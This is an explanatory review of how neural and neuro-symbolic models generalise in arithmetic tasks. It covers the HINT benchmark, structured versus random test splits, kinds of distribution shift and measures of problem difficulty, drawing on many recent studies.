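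The training data contain only images and final answers, not the correct output for each of the three parts. Li and colleagues therefore use a method they call deduction-abduction. In the deduction step, the machine predicts the most likely symbols, tree and meanings, and calculates an answer. If the answer is wrong, the abduction step looks for a small change that would make it right: a different reading of a symbol, a rearranged branch or a different value. The machine then trains each part on the corrected version as if it were the true solution.

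Suppose the machine misreads (3 + 2) × 8 as (8 + 2) × 8 and gets 80 instead of 40. Starting at the top of the tree, it calculates that if the last 8 is correct, the bracket must equal 5, which it would if its first digit were a 3. But reading the last 8 as a 4 would also give 40, since (8 + 2) × 4 = 40. The machine searches the more probable changes first, so its choice depends partly on which digit looks more like its proposed replacement. It may choose wrongly, but a wrong reading that fits one answer is unlikely to fit many others.

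The machine learned the meanings of the digits first, then addition and subtraction, and finally multiplication and division, whose programs use the earlier programs. Partway through training, its program for × returned zero if the second number was zero and otherwise returned the first number, which is correct only for multiplying by 0 or 1. Li and colleagues compare this order to the way children learn arithmetic.

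With symbols as input, the finished machine scored 98.0% on I, 97.3% on SS, 83.7% on LS, 95.9% on SL and 77.6% on LL, an average of 90.1%. It barely beat the best transformer on I and SS, but its score on SL was about eight times as high. Large values lowered its score only slightly, and length became its main weakness. With images as input, it averaged 76.0%.

Li and colleagues also checked each part separately. Perception identified 93.5% of symbols, and most of its errors involved the two brackets, which look alike. Given the correct symbols, the parser attached 88.1% of them to the right place. Most misplaced brackets did not affect the answer, because a bracket has no value of its own once the tree is complete. Given the correct symbols and tree, the programs computed 98.5% of answers correctly. The rest failed because the multiplication program called itself too many times and hit a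 preset limit, so those errors did not come from a wrong definition of ×.

### Did the machine learn arithmetic?

A sceptic can say that the designers supplied the hardest part by giving the machine the operation "add one". That operation takes 100 to 101 just as it takes 1 to 2, so once the machine has defined addition as repeated counting, the definition works the same way beyond the training range. The transformer had no such operation and had to work out from examples how strings of digits represent numbers. The only three-digit answer in those examples was 100. SL is therefore harder for a transformer than for a machine whose values are numbers from the start.

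Li and colleagues reply that the building blocks are universal. Their machine used the same core set to get perfect scores on SCAN and PCFG SET. But they based the set on the Peano axioms, a nineteenth-century definition of the whole numbers in terms of zero and "the next number", so it is very close to arithmetic for a general-purpose starting point.

The machine still had to learn which shape meant three, that multiplication comes before addition, and that division rounds up. Symbolic machinery doesn't guarantee success. The stack machine of Chen and colleagues had a perfect score on SCAN but scored about zero when Li and colleagues adapted it to HINT.

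Their paper also proves that, for any finite dataset, some version of the machine can reproduce every answer using only zero, "add one", the equality check and "if". In the proof, each input has a number, and one long program gives the first answer if the input is number 0, the second if it is number 1, and so on. This program is a lookup table, so it has no answer for a new problem.

The theorem shows that the building blocks can express pure memorisation just as well as arithmetic, so a perfect fit to the training data doesn't show whether a program will generalise. The search favoured the recursive programs because it weighs how well a program fits the examples against how probable it is given the building blocks. A rule for multiplication takes one line, while a table of products takes many. Li and colleagues also say that they included recursion partly to improve generalisation.

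The machine learned what HINT's symbols mean in terms of counting, which its designers had built in. Li and colleagues do not report two experiments that could show how much the learning and the built-in counting each contributed: removing recursion from the building blocks, and training a transformer to write programs with the same blocks.

Designers can also build in something other than counting, such as a loop that breaks a long problem into short ones. *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems* (Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti, 2025) describes a system whose parts are all neural networks. One network finds a piece of a formula that is ready to solve, such as (15 + 5), another replaces it with 20, and a third puts the result back into the formula. The system repeats these steps until only one value remains. The designers fixed this loop, but the networks had to learn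 the individual sums. The system solved formulas more complex than those in its training data and outperformed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

### Pretrained models and handwritten sums

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, have seen a lot of handwriting and arithmetic before they are tested. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) asked several of these models to identify handwritten symbols one at a time, then passed the symbols to an ordinary program that did the arithmetic, so the scores measure only how well the models read the symbols. On sums of five MNIST digits, GPT-4o reached 86.0% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 81.5%, while Scallop, a neuro-symbolic system trained for the task, reached 97.5%. On HWF formulas with three digits and two operators, Gemini got 71.0% and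 Scallop 96.6%.

A score of 86% on five-digit sums corresponds to reading about 97% of digits correctly, so the models recognised individual digits more accurately than their scores on sums suggest. *Casper* (2026) extends the test to sums of 1,024 handwritten digits, where even a recogniser that is 99.5% accurate on each digit would get fewer than 1% of the sums right.

Scallop's lead also came partly from familiarity with the dataset. In one example from Stein and colleagues, a digit labelled 2 looks more like a 1. Gemini read it as a 1, so its sum was marked wrong, while Scallop read it as a 2, matching the label. When the researchers added a little visual noise to the HWF images, Scallop lost 21 points and the prompted model lost only 6.

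Another comparison used two smaller pretrained models, each with about seven billion parameters. In *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*, Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025) put up to three MNIST digits in a single image and tested combinations of digits absent from the training data. Their own system, which had the rule of addition built in, got 90% of these sums right. The better pretrained model got 59.9%. An ordinary image network trained on the task fell from 79.9% on familiar combinations to 3.4% on new ones. Colamonaco and colleagues accept that the comparison with the pretrained models isn't strictly fair, because those models weren't trained on the task.

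All these models are now old. No HINT scores for the vision-language models of 2025 or 2026 seem to have appeared, but newer models have been tested on related tasks. In *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), the best model graded 288 handwritten arithmetic answers from middle-school pupils in Ghana with 95% accuracy. Copying out whole expressions is a stricter test. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Qwen3-VL for Handwritten Mathematical Expression Recognition* (2026), a model trained further on expressions from CROHME, the source of HINT's handwriting, copied only 43.7% of them without an error. Before the extra training, it had read 9 × 9 + 13 × 13 as 99 + 1313.

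The most recent study, *DiploMat* (Kawakatsu and Ishiyama, 2026), also uses CROHME handwriting. Models were asked to copy out equations, some of which were false by one digit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 copied 94.3% of the true equations exactly but only 83.4% of the false ones. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 94.1% and 86.1%.

Some errors turned a false equation into a true one. For example, a model shown 37 × 9 = 533 might write 37 × 9 = 333. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama used each model's other mistakes to estimate how often it would produce the true equation by accident. Opus 5.5 produced it 11 times in 900 readings, against an expected 1.6. GPT-6.1 Sol did so 10 times against an expected 2.9, too few to be conclusive. Nine of ten smaller, openly available models clearly made more corrections than misreading would explain.

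The smaller models usually read the digit correctly when asked for that digit alone, and they almost never corrected the same equations in typed form. So their knowledge of arithmetic was affecting how they copied handwriting. For such models, a perception test that uses whole equations also partly tests semantics. Showing the symbols one at a time removes the arithmetic, and it brought six of the ten models below the threshold Kawakatsu and Ishiyama had set for unexplained corrections. But it also removed context that helps with unclear handwriting, and the models' accuracy on true equations fell by at least 24 points.

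## How the choice of test problems decides what a score means

The networks' scores on HINT varied so widely because Li and colleagues chose each test set to test something different. Many testers instead hold back a random sample of their problems. In arithmetic, a learner can get a perfect score on such a sample without being able to add in general.

### What a random test leaves out

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 00 to 99, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. Because the tens digit can be zero, these sums contain all 200 local rules, including the 19 that never occur in sums of numbers from 10 to 99. Shintani held back a random fifth of the sums and tested a simple non-neural baseline on them. The baseline collects the local rules in the training sums and recombines them to answer new ones.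 It scored 100%.

Suppose 47 + 38 is one of the sums held back. The baseline can still work it out column by column:

- The units column is 7 + 8 with no incoming carry. The training sum 17 + 28 = 45 has the same units column, so the baseline writes 5 and carries 1.
- The tens column is 4 + 3 with an incoming carry. The training sum 49 + 35 = 84 has the same tens column, so the baseline writes 8 and carries nothing.
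- With nothing to carry, the hundreds digit is 0, and the answer is 085.

When a random fifth of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 is held out for testing, both columns of a test sum will almost certainly have appeared in the training data, even though the model has not seen the sum itself. Each column, meaning two digits and any carry into them, occurs in at least 45 of the sums, and the chance that all of those are held out is less than one in 10³¹.

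To test a model on new columns, a tester has to withhold them from training on purpose. The table shows the baseline's results when Shintani did this, with and without the added knowledge that swapping the two numbers leaves the answer unchanged.

| Test | Missing from training | Baseline | Baseline that can swap the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | Nothing systematic | 100% | 100% |
| Units pairs | Some pairs of units digits | 0% | 85% |
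| Tens pairs | Some pairs of tens digits with a given incoming carry | 0% | 70% |
| Carry chains | Carries that run through successive columns | 0% | 0% |
| Order | Some sums in one of their two orders | 9% | 100% |

The last column shows a weakness in the harder tests. If 7 + 8 is missing from the units column but 8 + 7 is still there, a learner can work out the missing sum just by knowing that order doesn't matter in addition. Testers who want to withhold a pair of digits should do so in both orders.

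Schoolchildren also add by looking up one column at a time and carrying, but they use the same rules in every column, and the baseline probably doesn't. A learner that never saw 7 + 8 in the units column could have learned it from the tens column of 71 + 82, so the baseline's 0% on units pairs suggests that it keeps a separate table for each column. If so, it has no table for adding two hundreds digits, and it can answer every two-digit sum but no sum of two three-digit numbers.

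The claim that two-digit sums contain every rule needed for longer ones holds only for a learner that already treats all columns alike. A network has to learn that the hundreds column follows the same rules as the others, and no sum of two-digit numbers shows this.

Random tests also miss rare problems. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a small transformer to sort four numbers drawn at random from 0 to 9,999, and it learned to sort lists drawn the same way perfectly. On lists with one number of each length from one to four digits, such as 15, 4, 5303, 920, it got fewer than 10% right. Only about one random list in 57,000 has this pattern, so a random test of 10,000 lists would probably not include any.

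Unusual test problems don't always reveal a failure, though. Zhao and colleagues also trained transformers to add two, three or four numbers up to 999, then tested them on sums with the largest possible carry in every column. The transformer that added two numbers scored 99.99%, and the one that added four scored 95.2%. Only about one in 9,400 random four-number sums has such large carries, but a million training sums would still include about a hundred of them. The structured splits in the table, by contrast, remove some columns from training altogether.

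The same kind of network can look perfect or poor depending on what the tester leaves out of training. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers of up to three digits, with the answers written units first. With nothing deliberately left out, the transformer scored 99.97%. When they removed 500 of the 1,000 possible numbers from training, it scored 100% on sums that used those numbers. When they removed the digit 5 from the units place, it scored 66% on sums with a 5 there.

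The test with withheld numbers still rules out one shortcut. Lee and colleagues compared learning two-digit addition to filling in a 100 × 100 table of answers. The table is so regular that a simple algorithm can complete it almost perfectly from about 1,500 entries. But the algorithm can't fill in the sums for a number whose whole row and column are missing, and the transformer could. The withheld digit is a harder test because the transformer must apply what it learned about 5 in other places to the units place. So a tester has to decide which shortcut to rule out before choosing what to withhold.

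### Four failures in a small transformer

Shintani also trained transformers on all 10,000 two-digit sums. The smallest had one layer and represented each symbol with 16 numbers, so it had a few thousand parameters, compared with about 10.6 million in a standard model from Zhao and colleagues. It got 92% of the sums right, but they were all in its training data, so this score measures only how well it fitted that data. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra leading zero on each number, so that 49+07=056 became 049+007=0056, the score fell to 0.08%.

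The padded sums required the same arithmetic but put the symbols in different positions. In the original layout, the second symbol is always a units digit and the third is always the plus sign. In the new layout, the second is a tens digit and the third is a units digit, so a network that has tied each position to a role will use the wrong digits. Shintani also tried three other ways of marking position, and no marking at all, but none of these networks reached 0.1% on the padded sums.

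Adding the padded sums to the training data raised the score on them to 44% but lowered the score on the original layout to 59%. The 44% isn't evidence of generalisation, because the network had now trained on padded sums. The network still got no three-digit sums right when there was no carry into the hundreds column.

The next failure was in the hundreds digit. Two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so the hundreds digit in every training answer is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 if it doesn't. A network can therefore get this digit right in training by detecting only whether the tens column carries. For 241 + 320 = 561, where the tens column doesn't carry, such a network would output 0 for the hundreds digit instead of 5.

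To check this, Shintani tested whether a network trained on both layouts, with positions marked by place value, favoured the flag digit or the true digit. It strongly favoured the flag digit. Extra training on problems aimed at the mistake reversed the preference. A control network given the same amount of extra training on repeats of familiar sums still favoured the flag digit, so the reversal came from the content of the new problems rather than the additional practice.

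After this repair, the share of answers with the correct top two digits rose from almost zero to 69% on three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, but only 3.3% of answers were entirely correct. The network had learned the upper digits without learning to attach the right lower ones, which Shintani calls a failure of recomposition.

Shintani trained a network whose carry mistake had been repaired on four equal-sized sets of extra data, to find out what the network lacked. The table gives the resulting scores on three-digit sums with a carry into the hundreds.

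| Extra training data | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Control | 41.6% |
| Upper digits only | 41.4% |
| Lower digits only | 51.2% |
| Lower digits together with the correct upper digits | 70.0% |

Extra training on the upper digits didn't help, and extra training on the lower digits helped most when those digits appeared with the correct upper digits. But even the control scored far above the 4.5% the network had reached on these sums after the carry repair. The comparison doesn't explain that rise, which is larger than the gain from the best set of extra data.

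Shintani repeated the comparison with a two-layer network twice as wide, and the same dataset was best. Among this network's wrong answers that had the top two digits right, 95–97% were wrong only in the tens digit. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column didn't carry and too high when it did. Training data designed to correct errors in both directions raised the score on sums with four-digit answers from 66% to 82%. The network trained on this data beat its control in nine of ten pairs of runs.

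The controls make this diagnosis persuasive, but the final 82% doesn't show that a network can extrapolate from two-digit sums. Teaching the network that the hundreds digit isn't a flag requires examples whose answers two-digit sums can't produce, so the repairs must have included larger numbers.

Choosing the training with knowledge of the test is legitimate when the aim is to find faults, but it undermines a benchmark. Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found this problem in a popular test of answering questions about images. The test's designers had made some answers more common in training than in the test, and others less common. Most published methods exploited knowledge of this change, for example by mostly answering "yes" where "no" had been the usual training answer. Researchers also used the test set to choose between models.

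It is also unclear whether larger models fail in the same order. Shintani tried only two very small model sizes and acknowledges that the study doesn't systematically vary model size, the training method or the way the sums are written.

### Kinds of shift

A systematic difference between training and test data is called a *shift*. The table gives an arithmetic example of six kinds.

| What changes | Training | Test |
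|---|---|---|
| Symbols | A few short sums in which *x* stands for 11 | *x* × 3 − 2 |
| Combinations | Sums with a 5 in any place except the units | 32 + 45 |
| Length | Sums of two-digit numbers | 347 + 285 |
| Magnitude | Sums of numbers from 10 to 49 | 83 + 12 |
| Format | 49+07=056 | 049+007=0056 |
| Rule | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 − 5 = 0 |

The change of rule differs from the rest in a way that Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, make precise. They reviewed more than 400 papers on generalisation in language processing and classified each experiment by its motivation, the type of generalisation, the kind of shift, the source of the data and the stage of training at which the shift occurs. To define the kinds of shift, they split the probability of meeting a problem *x* with the answer *y* into two factors:

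*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *p*(*x*) describes how often each problem occurs, and *p*(*y* | *x*) describes which answer goes with it. In a *covariate shift*, the problems change but the relation between problem and answer stays the same. The first five rows of the table are covariate shifts, because ordinary arithmetic still gives the right answers. In a *label shift*, the same problem gets a different answer. In a *full shift*, both factors change.

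The last row shows a label shift from school subtraction to HINT's version, in which results never go below zero. A learner that understands school subtraction perfectly will answer −2 and be marked wrong, because HINT's answer is 0. Hupkes and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as good generalisation here. One remedy is to tell the learner which rule applies, since this can turn the label shift into a covariate shift.

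Other kinds of shift are hard to separate because of the way people write numbers. If a test sum includes a whole number larger than any the learner had to add in training, that number either has more digits or combines its digits in a new way. The sum 83 + 12 is no longer than the training sums in the table, but 83 has an 8 in the tens place, which the learner has seen only in answers, such as 41 + 42 = 83. A wrong answer could come from the larger value or from the digit's unfamiliar position. Padding with zeros separates length from value, since it makes a number longer without making it larger.

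According to *Tropical Attention* (2025), a paper on teaching algorithms to neural networks, success on new values is the clearest evidence in arithmetic that a model has learned a rule and not a lookup table. This is reasonable if the table stores whole problems, but Shintani's baseline succeeded on new sums using lookup tables for single columns, so the tester also needs to know which parts of the new problems appeared in training.

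### Near, far and "out-of-distribution"

Test problems can also differ from the training problems by varying amounts. In an experiment in *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes* (2025), a model does a mean-square calculation on four numbers, and the test problems move away from the training problems step by step. The training numbers lie between 0 and 10 and have a fractional part below one half, such as 3.2. The test numbers have a fractional part of at least one half, such as 3.7, and come from six ranges: 0 to 10, 1 to 11, and so on up to 5 to 15. The model's error grew as the range moved, even though the farthest range still overlaps half of the training range. A single test labelled "out-of-distribution" could therefore have given a much better or worse result depending on the range chosen.

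Testers can also search for a difficult split. *Splytters* (2026) describes a software library with 31 ways of dividing a dataset, some of which make the training and test data as different as possible. On a simple task of sorting points into two groups, the same kind of classifier scored 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five of the difficult ones.

A model can score lower in use than it does on a difficult split. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard and colleagues (2020) compared models' errors on several kinds of split with their errors on newly collected samples of language. Random splits consistently underestimated the errors on the new samples. Splits designed to maximise the distance between training and test data still underestimated them in four of seven cases.

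Whether a problem is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training data. The sum 347 + 285 is out-of-distribution for Shintani's network before the repairs, but it is an ordinary test problem for the transformers that Lee and colleagues trained on three-digit sums. If a tester reports only that a model "generalised out-of-distribution", a reader can't tell whether the model handled longer numbers, a new digit or a slightly different mixture of familiar sums.

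Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that the term's ambiguity can lead people to believe they have made general progress when it holds only in limited cases. They criticise the common definition, under which any difference between the training and test distributions is enough, and provide a template for stating the scope of a shift. For an arithmetic test, the statement should at least give the range and format of the training numbers and how they were sampled. Hupkes and colleagues use the term *assumed shift* for cases where researchers claim that the test data differ from the training data without checking, sometimes because they have no access to the training data.

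### Measuring the distance from the training data

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided that uncertainty by listing every possible problem before choosing any for training. Their task reverses the usual one. The model receives 1,000 input-output pairs and has to write a formula that turns each input into its output. Given (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and so on, it could write *x* + *x*.

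The formulas contain the variable *x*, the four basic operations, sine, cosine, the exponential function, the logarithm and the square root. They contain no written numbers, although *x* − *x* gives 0 and exp(*x* − *x*) gives 1. Voigt and colleagues generated all formulas with up to six operations and discarded those that didn't produce enough valid outputs, which left about 7 million. They trained transformers on a million at a time and tested them on 1,000 other formulas. An answer counted as correct if it matched the target function on all 1,000 inputs, even if the formula looked different.

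They measured the distance between formulas in two ways. *Syntactic* distance compares small fragments of the formulas' tree diagrams. *Semantic* distance compares the shapes of the formulas' graphs after rescaling, so *x* and *x* + *x* count as identical because both give a straight line.

In one experiment, Voigt and colleagues trained models on the 80% of formulas nearest the centre of the collection and tested them on the outer 20%. When they defined the outer region by syntax, single-attempt accuracy was 18.8% on held-out inner formulas and 13.0% on outer ones. When they defined it by semantics, accuracy was 13.1% in both regions. So the models could produce functions with unfamiliar shapes about as well as familiar ones, but did worse when the formula needed an unfamiliar structure. Larger models were more accurate overall, but had a wider accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar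 structures.

On HINT, by contrast, the networks failed worst on large values and did better on longer expressions. The two findings are compatible because "semantics" means something different in each. Rescaling the graphs removes differences in magnitude, and a model that writes formulas never has to write a large number digit by digit.

Another experiment kept the whole range of formulas available in training but changed how often each kind appeared. Voigt and colleagues call this a shift in *density*, as opposed to a shift in *support*, where the test formulas come from a region with no training examples. A model trained on an even spread of graph shapes scored 30.5% on tests drawn the same way, but only about 10% on tests drawn in two other ways. A model trained on a mixture diverse in both structure and behaviour scored about 19% on all three, so a tester who used only the first test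 would have preferred the less robust model.

Voigt and colleagues tested models on formulas sampled differently from the training data. The formulas the models solved were, on average, closer to a training example than those they failed. The researchers suggest that the models work by approximate retrieval from similar examples instead of building formulas from first principles. This is plausible, but formulas farther from the training examples may be harder for other reasons. Length alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, since the models solved short and long formulas at roughly the same rate.

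In the main experiment, a new test formula could also have an equivalent in the training data, because different formulas can compute the same function, as *x* and *x* + *x* − *x* do. When Voigt and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the shortest formula for each function, the highest single-attempt score in the density tests fell from 30.5% to 2.4%. They attribute the fall to removing equivalent formulas, but they also cut the training set from a million examples to 100,000, which could account for some of it.

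In the stricter version, the models still did worse on formulas with unfamiliar structure. With ten attempts at each problem, they solved 3.7% of the inner formulas and 1.6% of the outer ones.

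## How difficulty is graded

Voigt and colleagues' models may have failed because the formulas were unfamiliar or because they were harder. To tell which, a tester needs a measure of difficulty that depends only on the problem.

Designers of arithmetic datasets usually vary the number of digits, carries, operators or distinct skills in a problem, the depth of nesting, or the size of the intermediate values. These quantities tend to rise together as problems get longer, so a tester who plots accuracy against one of them may be measuring the effect of another.

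### Problems of the same size

5000 × 3000 and 4967 × 3858 are both products of two four-digit numbers. The first takes one multiplication, 5 × 3 = 15, with six zeros written after the result. By the school method, the second takes 16 single-digit multiplications and a lot of carrying before the four rows add up to 19,162,686. A third product, 1111 × 1111, also takes 16 multiplications, but they are all 1 × 1 and no column adds up to more than 4, so there is nothing to carry.

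Counting carries is also an imperfect measure, because sums with the same number of carries can differ in difficulty. The sums 5678 + 6789 = 12,467 and 1234 + 8766 = 10,000 both have four. In the first, every pair of digits adds up to more than 9, so a learner can tell that a column carries without looking at its neighbours. In the second, only the units digits add up to 10, and every other column carries only because the column to its right did. Changing 8766 to 8765 removes all four carries and gives 9,999. Some testers therefore measure the length of the carry chain, which is the number of columns that a carry runs through.

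Arithmetic expressions, such as those in HINT, can be deeply nested even when they have few operators, and can have large intermediate values even when the final answer is small.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) measured how much the shape of an expression matters. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, one way to reach 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2 is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

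Every four-number solution has three operators, but the smallest model's accuracy depended on how it grouped the numbers. Its answers were correct 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another, 77% when it divided a group of three by a single number, and 61% when it divided a single number by a group of three. The last two shapes are equally deep. Park and colleagues suggest the last is hardest because the model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to the division before working out the group of three. In their largest model, the gap between those two shapes shrank to three percentage points.

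Countdown problems are usually generated by a program that builds expressions at random. Such a program can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one. If it then keeps only answers from 1 to 99, it discards most of the multiplications and divisions. The average score on such a dataset mainly measures addition, so Park and colleagues chose each problem's pattern first and then its numbers.

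### Multiplication in text, images and sound

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, built a benchmark around differences in difficulty like that between 5000 × 3000 and 4967 × 3858. Its factorial design independently varies the length of the numbers, how many digits are zero, whether the problem is in numerals or words, and whether the model receives typed text, an image or a recording. Templates control where the zeros go, so one produces numbers like 400 and another produces numbers like 407. The paired part has 10,000 multiplication problems, each presented as text, as an image and, where possible, as audio.

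Balter and colleagues grade each product by its *arithmetic load*, counting the digits of both numbers together:

load = total digits × non-zero digits

| Problem | Digits | Non-zero digits | Load | Products of non-zero digits | Carrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 × 36 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | Yes |
| 5000 × 3000 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 1 | No |
| 1111 × 1111 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 16 | No |
| 4967 × 3858 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 16 | Yes |

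Load correctly grades 5000 × 3000 as much easier than 4967 × 3858, but it also grades 5000 × 3000 the same as 47 × 36, and 1111 × 1111 the same as 4967 × 3858. Balter and colleagues offer load only as a rough stand-in for the number of operations, and acknowledge that it doesn't account for carries or shortcuts. In their checks, more complicated measures that counted carries predicted accuracy only slightly better.

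For each model and format, they fitted a curve that gives the chance of a correct answer at each load. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with typed numerals, the curve is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(11.08 − 0.1614 × load))

For numbers without zeros, the predicted accuracy is 99.5% for two three-digit numbers (load 36), 68% for two four-digit numbers (load 64) and less than 1% for two five-digit numbers (load 100). It falls below 50% at a load of 69. Across the models with fitted curves, this threshold load ranged from about 50 to 75.

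Load explained between 35% and 69% of the variation in correctness, and more than half of it in 21 of the 26 combinations of model and format. That is a lot for such a simple formula, but two products with the same load can still differ considerably in difficulty. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100, so Balter and colleagues extended its test to 400. It began making mistakes at around 360, on products of two ten-digit numbers. It also wrote at least ten times as much as the other models, so the load a model can handle may depend partly on how much working it does.

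The paired formats help distinguish misreading from miscalculation. A model that multiplies well but reads badly should do worse on an image than on the typed version of the same problem. GPT-5.4's threshold was 69 for typed numerals and 67 for images of numerals, so most of its errors must have come after it had read the numbers. In separate perception checks, Balter and colleagues found that models read the numbers with over 99% accuracy in every format, even when they often multiplied them wrongly.

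They conclude that the models fail mainly at calculation. The results for xAI's Grok 4.20 support this less well. Its threshold fell from 70 for typed numerals to 62 for images of numerals and 51 for images of number words. If it read the words correctly, the format must somehow have disrupted the calculation. The images were also clean and computer-rendered, so they were far easier to read than the handwriting that models miscopied in Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's study.

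### Nine dimensions of difficulty

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to vary nine features of a problem one at a time. They tested seven language models from 2024 and 2025 and concluded that five of the features were enough to describe a model's weaknesses.

| Feature | Range tested | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | 1 to 8 levels | Keep |
| Parallel results | 2 to 200 small products, added together | Keep |
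| Branch complexity | 0 to 30 operations in each of two branches | Keep |
| Repeated terms | The same number added 5 to 300 times | Keep |
| Chain length | 1 to 12 steps, each using the previous result | Keep |
| Length | 5 to 751 symbols | Proxy for nesting depth and chain length |
| Size of numbers | 1 to 15 digits | Matters only in combination with the operation |
| Operation | 12 operations, from negation to powers | Little effect within this range |
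| Ambiguity | 8 problem types, with one to four or more methods of solution | Proxy for the operations involved |

The size of the numbers depends on the operation because adding two 15-digit numbers takes 15 column additions, while multiplying them takes 15 × 15 = 225 single-digit products. The reasoning is sound, but this part of the study used only multiplication problems, so it didn't test the claim that long additions are manageable.

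The scoring is a bigger problem. Patil and colleagues accepted any answer within 0.5% of the right one, so 19,200,000 would pass as the answer to 4967 × 3858. With this tolerance, GPT-4o Mini scored 100% on products of eight-digit numbers. Balter and colleagues' fitted curve gives the larger GPT-4o less than a 1% chance of getting a product of two five-digit numbers exactly right. The tolerance probably accounts for most of that difference.

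Patil and colleagues emphasize the parallel results most. In problems such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5 + …, all seven models scored 100% with up to 12 products and 0% with 30. The largest model had about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest but failed at the same point. Patil and colleagues interpret this as a hard limit on how many results a transformer can hold at once.

But a learner can solve such a problem without holding 30 results, by adding each product to a running total, and the prompt asked the models to work step by step. More products also make a longer expression. Measured in the study's notation, 20 to 30 products take up 79 to 119 symbols, and the models' scores on plain rows of additions had already begun to drop sharply at 75. Perhaps the models were just losing track of their position in a long row of numbers.

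The cut-offs may also be less sharp than they look. The paper gives 50 problems for each level, but some of its scores are 17% and 67%, which are impossible with 50 problems. These scores would fit one and four correct answers out of six.

### OMEGA's levels

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset built from 40 problem templates, each with its own scale of difficulty. In the template for greatest common divisors, the numbers have 4 to 7 digits at level 1, 10 to 12 at level 2, 15 to 20 at level 3, 20 to 25 at level 4 and at least 25 at level 5. Matrices have 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9 rows at levels 1 to 5. Problems at the same level in different templates may therefore not be equally hard. Even within a template, the number of digits is only a rough guide to difficulty. Euclid's method of repeated division finds the greatest common divisor of 800 and 400 in one step, but needs ten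 for 144 and 89.

Sun and colleagues tested three kinds of generalisation, which they call exploratory, compositional and transformative. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model from Alibaba, on 1,000 problems at a time.

*Exploratory* generalisation means solving harder problems of a familiar type. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised the model's accuracy at level 3 by 53 points on one kind of logic puzzle, but only from 6% to 10% on greatest common divisors. In a summary for the research institute Ai2, also titled *OMEGA*, co-author Dziri (2025) reports average gains of 38 points on familiar levels and 19 on harder ones.

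Sun and colleagues then trained the model on levels 1 to 4 and tested it at level 5. Its accuracy on greatest common divisors stayed at 3% from before any training, through training on levels 1 and 2, to the end of training on levels 1 to 4.

Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning may not carry a model beyond its existing abilities. But the training may also have had few correct answers to reinforce, since the untrained model found few at level 3 and probably fewer at level 4. The limit on answer length could be another cause. In training, the model could write at most 6,336 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer. To show that the problems fit within the limits of leading models, Sun and colleagues made a deliberately high estimate that a level 5 problem about sorting letters into boxes takes 14,000 tokens, more than twice what their own trained model was allowed.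 They give no estimate for greatest common divisors, but Euclid's method takes about 50 divisions for two random 25-digit numbers, compared with about ten for five-digit numbers.

*Compositional* generalisation means combining skills that the model practised separately. Training on greatest common divisors of whole numbers and on the roots of polynomials did not improve results on problems that required both. The largest gain was from 5% to 20%, on counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular 12-sided polygon. Sun and colleagues treat this problem as a combination of rotating polygons and matching patterns of letters. A person could be good at both and still not see that they help with counting rectangles, so the number of skills in a problem is partly the designer's judgement.

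Other experiments suggest that learning to combine skills at all is harder than combining more of them. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second uses the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. The smallest model scored 69%, compared with 40% without training on pairs, and the largest scored 78%, compared with 58%. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on longer chains helped only if the model had already been trained on two-part chains, although the paper notes that another study found otherwise. Park and colleagues removed A ÷ B + C and every pattern built on it from their Countdown training, and the model still learned to use those patterns, though it had been combining the same four operations in other ways throughout.

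*Transformative* generalisation means giving up a practised method for a better one. In one example, the training problems ask for the number of paths through a grid with scattered blocked cells. The test problem has a 10 × 10 grid with a wall across it and a single gap, which leaves only ten paths. OMEGA grades these problems by grid size, so this one would rank above level 5, yet it is easy for anyone who notices the wall. Accuracy on transformative problems mostly stayed low after training, often at 0%. On one set about matrices, it fell from 70% to 40%.

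### Where accuracy falls, and why

Grading problems by difficulty can show where accuracy changes, but several causes can produce the same pattern of scores. Because small errors add up over many steps, a learner that knows the right procedure could score much like one that never learned to handle long problems.

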